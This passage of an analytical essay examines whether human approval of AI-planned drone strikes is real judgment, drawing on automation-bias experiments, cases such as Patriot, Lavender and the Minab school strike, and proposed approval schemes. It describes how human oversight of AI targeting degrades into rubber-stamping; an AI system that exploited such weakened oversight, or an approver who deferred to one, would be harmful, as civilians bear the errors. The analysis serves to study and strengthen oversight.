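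A person who judges plans rather than merely approving them will approve sound plans more often than flawed ones. This difference can seldom be measured in real operations, because nobody knows which approved plans were flawed unless something goes wrong. Experimenters can measure it by planting flaws in some of the plans.

### Advice about a single target

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, long predates current AI. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned designers of military software about the ethical issues it raises. Her tests of a screen for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles had shown the potential for automation bias, and that more automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*,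 badly designed interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who was in charge of the directive that year. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human adviser. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently.

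In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the earlier test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

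In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. This is the best evidence so far against the view that soldiers simply do what the computer recommends.

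The comparison has weaknesses. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later. The cadets were volunteers, and more of them were men and studied technical subjects. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores too, but they do not claim that West Point's training caused the difference.

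They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. For the cadets it is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they got AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them). If these are the same rounds, they include many in which the cadet's first answer was already right and didn't need to change.

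Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still under test. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An approver who hears that a play "passed its tests" may therefore examine it less carefully, even if the tests didn't cover crane trucks.

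#### When people can't check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but its opinions were in fact random.

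| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Identified correctly before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identified correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final decisions were less accurate than chance. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box and in 68% of disagreements with the animated humanoid, so a plain planning screen could have much the same influence. People who had identified the target as civilian were less willing to change their minds than people who had identified an enemy, which suggests that participants took the deaths seriously.

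Holbrook and colleagues tested students and members of the public, and they stress that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. Their percentages also aren't directly comparable with West Point's, because they counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. A rough correction based on the practice scores would put the West Point figures at about 11% for cadets and 35% for the public, still well below Holbrook's.

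The remaining gap most likely arose because Holbrook's participants had no way to check the answer. The symbol was gone from the image and they remembered it only faintly, whereas participants in the easier West Point rounds could find the answer by looking at the aircraft and the guide. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* fits this explanation. In its shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments, AI that analyzed images had no significant effect in simple situations where people were confident in what they saw.

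The premise about summaries therefore appears to matter more than the one about speed. Cadets with seven or ten seconds and something to check usually kept their own answer, while Holbrook's participants could look at the target image as long as they liked and still gave way. The operator in Play A has six images to examine, but the approver in Play B has only the map and the software's test results, with no launchers to look at. An operator who must consent to each of Play B's targets during the attack does get an image, but the same software chose it, perhaps with a box already drawn around the target.

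### Advice about whose lives to risk

A person approving a play has to both recognize a launcher and decide how much danger to civilians is acceptable. The way a plan presents the trade-off can influence that decision.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command center with either a talking robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving civilians meant losing soldiers, and chose among five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving the soldiers and losing the civilians, with about 4 million.

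After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 of the 62 people changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original answer. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive.

No group answered three times without advice, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked again. Even so, half the cadets changed their answers to a question about millions of lives after a short written recommendation that gave them no new facts. People may also answer differently when a play's summary leads with "protects the air corridor" than when it leads with "clinic 300 meters from likely targets", even if both summaries describe the same plan.

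In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might die. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted with the AI's input. They also reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. If these results hold outside the laboratory, the people who set a planner's defaults partly decide how much risk the approver accepts, and the approver feels less responsible for it.

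### Rules written in advance

The reply to the rubber-stamp argument depends on how deciding beforehand compares with deciding case by case. The nearest test of this comparison did not involve weapons. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Everyone had the same assigned tasks, which required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

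One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. The third group wrote four standing rules in advance, for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. People blocked 54% when an AI model screened the actions and 40% when they set standing rules. The lower rate with standing rules is weak evidence against advance approval, because that group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to people during the day. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

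Few rules decided actions in advance, but those that did worked better. The "allow" and "never" rules decided 46 unwanted actions and blocked 31 of them, or 67%. The comparison isn't fair, because people chose "never" mainly for private information, where every action in the simulated day was unwanted. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

Yan's experiment is therefore better evidence about postponed decisions than about advance ones. It can't explain why the rule writers were so lenient when asked. They may have thought the rules were already protecting them. For the same reason, a commander who has spent an hour approving a play might pay less attention to an alert from the drones 30 minutes later.

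The AI model flagged every unwanted action, yet people who saw only its selection were no stricter than people who saw every action, so fewer interruptions did not lead to closer scrutiny. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling firmly in control, so an officer's feeling of control over a play is poor evidence of human control.

The participants were lay people who spent about 11 minutes on the study and had nothing at stake. Yan also assigned all later recruits to the rule-writing group, although the gap remained without them. A rule about "spending money" covers every future purchase, so it is closer to Play C than to Play A.

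### What refusing costs

Participants in all of these experiments lost nothing by rejecting advice, and had no superior waiting for the launchers to be destroyed. They also often received wrong advice, about half the time in the West Point and Holbrook experiments. A play that the military has fielded should be right far more often, which probably makes real approvers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. If that applies here, people are likely to approve a play less carefully after it has worked many times.

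Nearly all the military participants were cadets, who have never approved a strike. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI-enabled technology in a large war, with randomly varied features, and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also higher for non-lethal uses, systems under some human control, and systems under international regulation.

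The officers rated technology, not plans, so the survey shows what they value but not whether they would catch a bad plan. Their trust may not even predict their approvals, since Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve such weapons without trusting them. An officer may sign for Play B because the commander wants it or because the unit has no alternative. It would then be a mistake to treat the signature as proof of judgment, as the last premise of the rubber-stamp argument describes, even if the officer is well informed.

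### Whom people blame

Delegating a choice to a machine can make wrongdoing easier. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments in which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin tested more than 8,000 people. Participants cheated significantly more when they could delegate the act to AI, and most readily when they only had to name a goal. In Miller's terms, this finding favors plays, which bind the machines to a method, over software that accepts a desired effect and works out how to achieve it.

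*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports another experiment, in which people divided money with a stranger and could involve an AI in the choice. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people were also more likely to involve it than selfish people, so the lower giving was not merely the result of selfish people choosing the AI. An officer who would hesitate to order a strike near a clinic might similarly find it easier to approve a play that leads to that strike.

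How outsiders assign blame is less clear. Tossell and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people tend to blame the machine when a human-machine team makes a mistake. In studies of medicine, people have divided responsibility between an autonomous system and the clinician supervising it. These results give mixed support to Elish's fear that the nearest operator absorbs the blame.

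The form of approval may also matter. Kahn and colleagues note that people generally judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the result is the same. The public might therefore be easier on an officer who failed to stop Play C than on one who clicked to approve the same strike, even though the first officer had more time to think. No published survey appears to have tested this with plays, but a method exists. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ask people to judge cause, blame and foreseeability in chains of events that include an AI.

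### The experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would give serving officers Play B's box and compare two ways of approving the same attack. One group would approve the whole play once, after 30 minutes with reconnaissance images, the software's test results and a legal adviser. The other would approve each launcher as the drones found it, with a few seconds for each decision.

This would compare the two practices as armed forces would probably use them, but it couldn't show whether any difference came from the timing of the approval or only from the time and help available. Two more groups would settle that, one approving the whole play alone and in a hurry, and the other approving each target with staff and without haste. Tightening the deadlines partway through would show whether officers check less as the pressure grows. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues did this with people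 matching missiles to missions in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*.

The experimenters would plant some flaws that are visible before take-off, such as a clinic on the map or a note that the software confuses crane trucks with launchers, and others that appear only during the attack, such as families driving into the target area. If the defenders of plays are right, officers with time and staff will catch most of the flaws visible beforehand. If approval is a formality, they will approve flawed plays about as often as sound ones, however long they have. Both sides should expect officers who approve in advance to miss the later flaws unless someone monitors the attack.

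Flaws would have to be rare, or the officers would look for them. Suppose one play in 20 is flawed, and the experimenters want to detect a drop in missed flaws from 40% in one group to 20% in another. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79 flawed plays per group.

If each officer reviews 20 plays, one of them flawed, the experiment needs 79 officers per group, or 316 across all four. West Point supplied 236 cadets for a 12-minute survey. Recruiting 316 officers with targeting experience, along with legal advisers, for a day or more would be much harder, which may be why nobody has run the experiment.

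Three details would make the results more useful:

- A current AI model should write the plans and their summaries. Advisers in the military experiments gave brief verdicts or scripted recommendations, and a fluent explanation of why a truck is a launcher may be harder to resist.
- Refusal should cost something, such as a delay that lets a launcher fire or a call from an impatient commander.
- The score should count sound attacks that officers wrongly stopped as well as bad ones they missed, since an officer who refuses everything also exercises no judgment.

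In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants edited an AI assistant's plan and then helped carry it out, and the researchers scored the plan and the execution separately. Scoring Play B the same way could show whether a wrong strike came from a flaw the officer accepted at the start or from a change that nobody noticed afterward.

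## Human approval in fielded weapons and targeting systems

In war, a plan's flaws don't have to be planted, as they are in experiments. No public record describes a play like B or C in combat, so the evidence comes from air defenses, targeting software and small attack drones. Some of these systems only recommend targets, and people order the strikes by other means. Others carry out an attack after a person has switched on a mode or marked a target. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. A play carries out an attack, but other software may have recommended the target.

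### Patriot crews in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly planes, killing three people. Its software had classified one, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 CNAS paper by a psychologist who worked on the system. In semi-automatic mode the crew must consent to a launch. In automatic mode the system engages without crew input, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004), which say the shoot-downs are believed to have happened in this mode. Other accounts include a human decision. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), describes the Navy pilot as killed "upon approval to fire". Britain's board of inquiry concluded in 2004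 that the crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense and had about a minute to decide. The board added that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. On that account, the crew could have vetoed the launch, and a short delay would probably have prevented it.

The crew had little information beyond the software's label. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft, and their crews could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but MIT Technology Review reports that the batteries had little or no contact with them.

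The board also criticized how the Army ran Patriot. The system operated mostly on automatic, and the Army had taught its crews to rely on the software, which would make sense during heavy missile attacks. But the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The two wrong shots amount to about 0.005% of sorties but 18% of the eleven targets in these figures (nine missiles and two friendly planes). Play B has the same problem in a box with many trucks and few launchers, where a low error rate per truck can still mean that a large share of the targets it strikes are ordinary trucks.

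The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which supports the critics of advance approval. But the automation also worked as the Army intended. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life. People made the opposite mistake in the same war, when an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they took for an enemy missile site.

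More control would also have required better-prepared crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the work of an Army research team that called the main human shortfall a "loss of effective control". Effective control meant that operators, not the automated system, ultimately decide whether to shoot. A crew with a minute to decide, a label it has learned to trust and no second source of information doesn't meet that standard, even if it presses the button.

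Choosing the mode and the classification rules was the closest equivalent to approving a play in this case. Those settings suited heavy enemy missile attacks, but the Army used them when many friendly planes were flying. An officer who approves Play B for a busy valley after it was tested in open desert makes the same mistake.

### The USS Vincennes

The 1988 shoot-down of Iran Air Flight 655 is the standard example of human error with a weapon that needed human approval to fire. The captain approved one shot at one aircraft minutes after it took off, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy's investigators found that he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He could have refused at any point before launch.

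The fighter label on the crew's displays was the crew's mistake, not a fault in the ship's Aegis system. According to the investigators, the system's recorded data showed an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was descending toward the ship. The investigators thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, with essentially no AI involved.

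Defenders of plays can cite this case because a rule written in advance, such as "do not fire on a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian code", would have spared the airliner if the software had enforced it. The software had the right data, and the people misread them. The example shows that a separate human decision on each target isn't a safeguard by itself. It supports Play B less, because Play B has no person to overrule the software when the software is wrong.

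### Lock-on in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine are the closest current equivalent of a machine that finishes an approved attack alone. The operator typically flies by live video, picks a target and locks on. Michael Carey writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that jamming routinely cuts the operator's link near the front. Software then steers the drone to the target, so the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters from impact.

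The operator in this case has approved one target, seconds earlier, from a current picture. Once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone back. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable are an exception, because an enemy cannot jam the cable and the operator can keep steering until the end of the flight.

At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for such a drone, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. If a civilian vehicle enters the box every two hours on average, as in the invented traffic used earlier, the chance of one arriving in that time is about 0.25%, compared with 28% over 40 minutes. The Ukrainian practice is therefore good evidence that a person's judgment can survive a short loss of contact, but it doesn't show much about plays that run for most of an hour.

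The shortage of operators' attention is harder to dismiss. Carey reports that even where links survive, operators face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and he describes approval in seconds as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He considers the requirement that a person approve every lethal engagement effectively dead. That goes further than his evidence, since he accepts that fiber-optic drones exist and that calmer settings still allow deliberate approval. He does establish that an army can't rely on per-target approval as its main protection against mistakes when the enemy can cut the link.

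Play B would also need software that finds targets by itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian interviewee, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven, the US military's targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Current software may do much better, but the person approving a play needs accuracy figures for that day's weather as well as the average.

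### Lavender

In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army treated its output much like an order. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

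The army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who have to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check of the target's sex would catch a wrong name only when the target was female, so it would miss most errors. The officer could reject any name but had almost no information on which to base a rejection.

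The two accounts agree that a human analyst was involved between the listing of a target and the strike, but they disagree about what the analyst did. Abraham's sources are anonymous but numerous, and their description is detailed. The army's denial concerns the system's purpose and the rules for using it, which leaves open how officers followed those rules on a busy night. The reported practice is an extreme case of rubber-stamping, but any force using plays could avoid it, since approving a play in advance does not require limiting review to 20 seconds.

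### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, which Palantir built, combines data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. In the Iran war that began on February 28, 2026, it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated attack plans, including directions and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

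A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average isn't the time spent reviewing each target, because many people work in parallel and staff prepare target lists before a war. Still, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each strike.

On the first morning, US cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The target record was therefore about ten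 years out of date.

#### What went wrong

Several news organizations have published accounts based on unnamed officials, and they assign the blame differently.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Military records still listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

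CNN's sources put more weight on haste. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

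That last point is hard to reconcile with CNN's account. If the platform warned that the intelligence was years old, the reviewers had a reason to doubt it, and the obvious next step would have been to check a current image. The other claims are consistent with one another. The record was wrong, the software passed it on with a recommendation, and the people who could have intervened either did not look or were no longer there. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true insofar as Maven repeated what the record held, but it doesn't settle whether a system should recommend a target while marking the supporting intelligence as stale.

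No public account names the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, and Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human decision. Staff had time to veto the target before launch. However, the approval and the software's recommendation relied on the same record, which was old, so the approval was not an independent check on the recommendation.

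The error in this case concerned the building's use, not its shape, so the figures on how well Maven recognizes objects have little bearing on it. Better image recognition would not have found the error without a prompt to look again.

#### The inquiry and the hearing

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, said the later delay was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Representative Jason Crow asked Secretary Hegseth on October 13 for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes. The elections were on November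 3, and the Pentagon had published nothing by November 26.

In the meantime, the only formal findings have come from outside the US government. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

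The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, discussed some of those issues at a hearing on September 16. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, among them Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio reports that witnesses told the commission's members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The list included no serving officer or Pentagon official, so nobody there could describe what the people who approved the Minab strike had seen.

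Both Lavender and Maven help people decide whom or what to attack. Militaries are also starting to use AI to help weigh expected harm to civilians, according to the Human Rights Watch briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). If that practice spreads, an approver may receive the target, the plan and the estimate of deaths from connected software. Even an hour's review with a legal adviser would then rely on that software's output alone, with no independent information to check it against.

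### A mistake made on the spot

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision he made 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

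Ramos had live information from people he trusted, and he could have refused. He uses the story to argue for human judgment, even though human judgment failed in it. He says close combat on the ground depends on reading intentions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he holds that software compares such a scene with statistical patterns without understanding it. He is open to machines as advisers, and thinks a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

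The story supports a narrower conclusion than its author draws. All of his sources pointed the same way, and none of them showed where the other Rangers were. Someone could have written a rule beforehand against firing at any location where friendly troops might be, and it would have helped. But Ramos knew at once that something had gone wrong and told his commander that the decision and responsibility were his, whereas the person who approved Play B might learn of a bad strike days later or never.

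Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered environments, such as high altitudes and the open ocean. By that standard, Play B is most defensible in an empty desert and least defensible in a town.

### What US officials now say

Vice President JD Vance said at the Air Force Academy in May 2026 that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", which ARI quotes in its letter to Congress. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said of the Iran war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav.

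Neither statement mentions swarms or uncrewed wingmen, the drones that the Air Force is developing to fly beside crewed fighters. Both could still allow these systems to use plays, because an official could call the approval of Play B, or even of Play C, a final decision on what to shoot. Only a statement that a person must choose each target, or must consent to each release, would exclude such plays.

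In a November 2023 interview, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, was more direct than current officials about the military reasons for not promising individual human decisions. He said that whether people make them would be the difference between winning and losing. His successors have not publicly adopted that position, but the current statements are general enough to be compatible with it.

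### How far the lessons transfer

| Case | What the software did | Nearest play | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Classified and engaged | Play C | Crew on watch; defended against things flying toward it |
| USS Vincennes | Displayed data | A Play B that asks consent for each target | No plan approved beforehand |
| Ukrainian drones after lock-on | Finished one attack | Play A | Seconds of autonomy, one target |
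| Lavender, as reported | Proposed people | Play A with a list that software drew up | Targets were people, and other units carried out the strikes |
| Maven in Minab | Proposed sites and drafted plans | Play A with a list that software drew up | A building that could not move |

The cases of recommending software are mainly relevant to Play A. At Minab, as in Play A, people approved named targets before the attack, and their approval was only as reliable as the record behind it. If Play A's six launchers came from a ranked list and someone confirmed them with a click, that approval deserves the same suspicion. These cases provide no evidence about what happens between approval and impact, which is where plays differ from ordinary strikes.

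For the Ukrainian drones, that interval is short and the target is specific, so losing the veto matters little. In Iraq, Patriot's settings stayed in place for weeks, while thousands of friendly planes flew overhead for each enemy missile. Play B falls between the two, and no case tests it directly.

Recommending an attack and carrying it out are also becoming less separate. Maven already drafts two parts of a play, the direction of attack and the choice of munition. If a commander could send that draft directly to a team of drones, one click would both approve the recommended target and start the attack. A single approval could then combine a stale record, as at Minab, with unsuitable settings, as in Iraq.

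### What investigators never see

Almost everything known about approvals in war comes from disasters. Every strike in this section that prompted an inquiry involved some human decision, as presumably did the thousands that prompted none. These failures can therefore show how an approval went wrong, but not how often approvals work.

Refusals are even less visible. If reviewers had removed 200 bad targets from the lists for Iran in the first month, the public record would look the same as if they had removed none. The missing refusals may make human approval look worse than it is. Unreported mistakes have the opposite effect, since a wrong strike on a lone truck in a valley is much less likely to come to light than one on a school in a city. Patriot is a partial exception, because the Defense Science Board could compare two shoot-downs with the total number of sorties flown.

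Larry Lewis, a specialist in reducing civilian harm who founded an AI center at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He said that in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A person with his name and employer briefed the Patriot task force in 2003 and 2004.

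The Senate committee's defense bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Near misses would be a useful addition because they include some of the bad plans that people caught. The repository would still leave out approvals that nobody had reason to question, including those where an officer approved a plan without reviewing it and happened to be right.

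## Rules and designs proposed to keep approval a real decision

Proposals to keep human judgment in armed drone operations would change what a person approves, how the software treats the approval, and how officers train for it. Most date from 2026. Nearly all accept that a person can't consent to every shot, so they look for an earlier decision that someone can make properly. None reports a test of its scheme on a strike play.

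### Approving ground instead of targets

Jamming in Ukraine led Michael Carey to propose, in a Lieber Institute article, a replacement for approval of each engagement as the main safeguard. Commanders would approve the drone's program, which sets the types of target it may strike, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. They would also approve a map divided into cells, each with a risk class, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. Testers would rate how reliably each drone runs each program. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right rating could attack by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a higher-rated drone could do so, and a person would have to control the others.

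The drone can follow these rules without a radio link because it carries the map, a clock and navigation equipment. When a cell's designation expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new one. Onboard navigation drifts when an enemy jams satellite signals, so Carey would bar a drone from acting alone in any cell where its position error could exceed a set tolerance.

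In Play B, this would protect the clinic next to a launcher, provided the staff knew about the clinic. It would also help in Play A, because a marked launcher that drove into the clinic's cell would come under that cell's rules. Play C is harder because Carey sets no limit on how long a designation can last. A commander could class an empty field as low-risk on Monday for the next 48 hours, and the designation would still be valid when the refugee camp appeared there.

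Short expiry times would fix that, but they create a lot of work. Suppose the staff divide the 100 square kilometers into 100 cells, renew each one every 40 minutes, and spend one minute on each renewal. Each round would take 100 minutes of staff time, so three officers would do little else. Over 48 hours they would make 7,200 decisions, which is 120 hours of work. They could reduce the load by treating a stretch of empty desert, where the danger is lowest, as one large cell.

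Carey admits that the hard part is keeping the designations right as the battle moves. He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by software, as long as people make the decision. But the approver would then again be judging a summary that software wrote. The scheme would help most clearly after a mistake, because every boundary would have an author, a time and an expiry, so an investigator could ask whether the cell's class was right when someone drew the boundary.

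### Counting the planning as judgment

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that policy focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgment as something exercised across the whole engagement process, and to declare that a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has exercised the judgment needed to launch.

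His scheme has four parts. Staff would earn certification through courses and graded simulated missions, as the Army's fire observers do. Authority to launch would vary with the weapon, from a division or joint task force for drones used deep in enemy territory down to a battalion for less contentious ones. A planning checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. After a mishap, the unit would have to investigate and report to a database like the one the military keeps for aviation safety.

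Two of Deveraux's scenarios resemble Plays B and C. In one, drones search chosen areas for command posts and rocket launchers while friendly aircraft are most vulnerable. In the other, armed drones hover over an enemy supply route as an "aerial minefield", and the planners might let them strike any group of three or more vehicles, which would include a column of fleeing families. He also mentions a stricter option, forbidding attacks on wheeled vehicles easily confused with civilian ones. That would rule out Play B if its launchers look like crane trucks. But he prefers to leave most such choices to commanders.

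The definition is the weak point, because if certified planning counts as judgment, a certified staff can never fail to exercise it, even if it copied the planning software's summary and finished the checklist in five minutes. Deveraux also concedes that many strikes in his first scenario would go unobserved, and that in his second a strike might happen without anyone knowing. So his mishap database would miss some of the mishaps that matter most.

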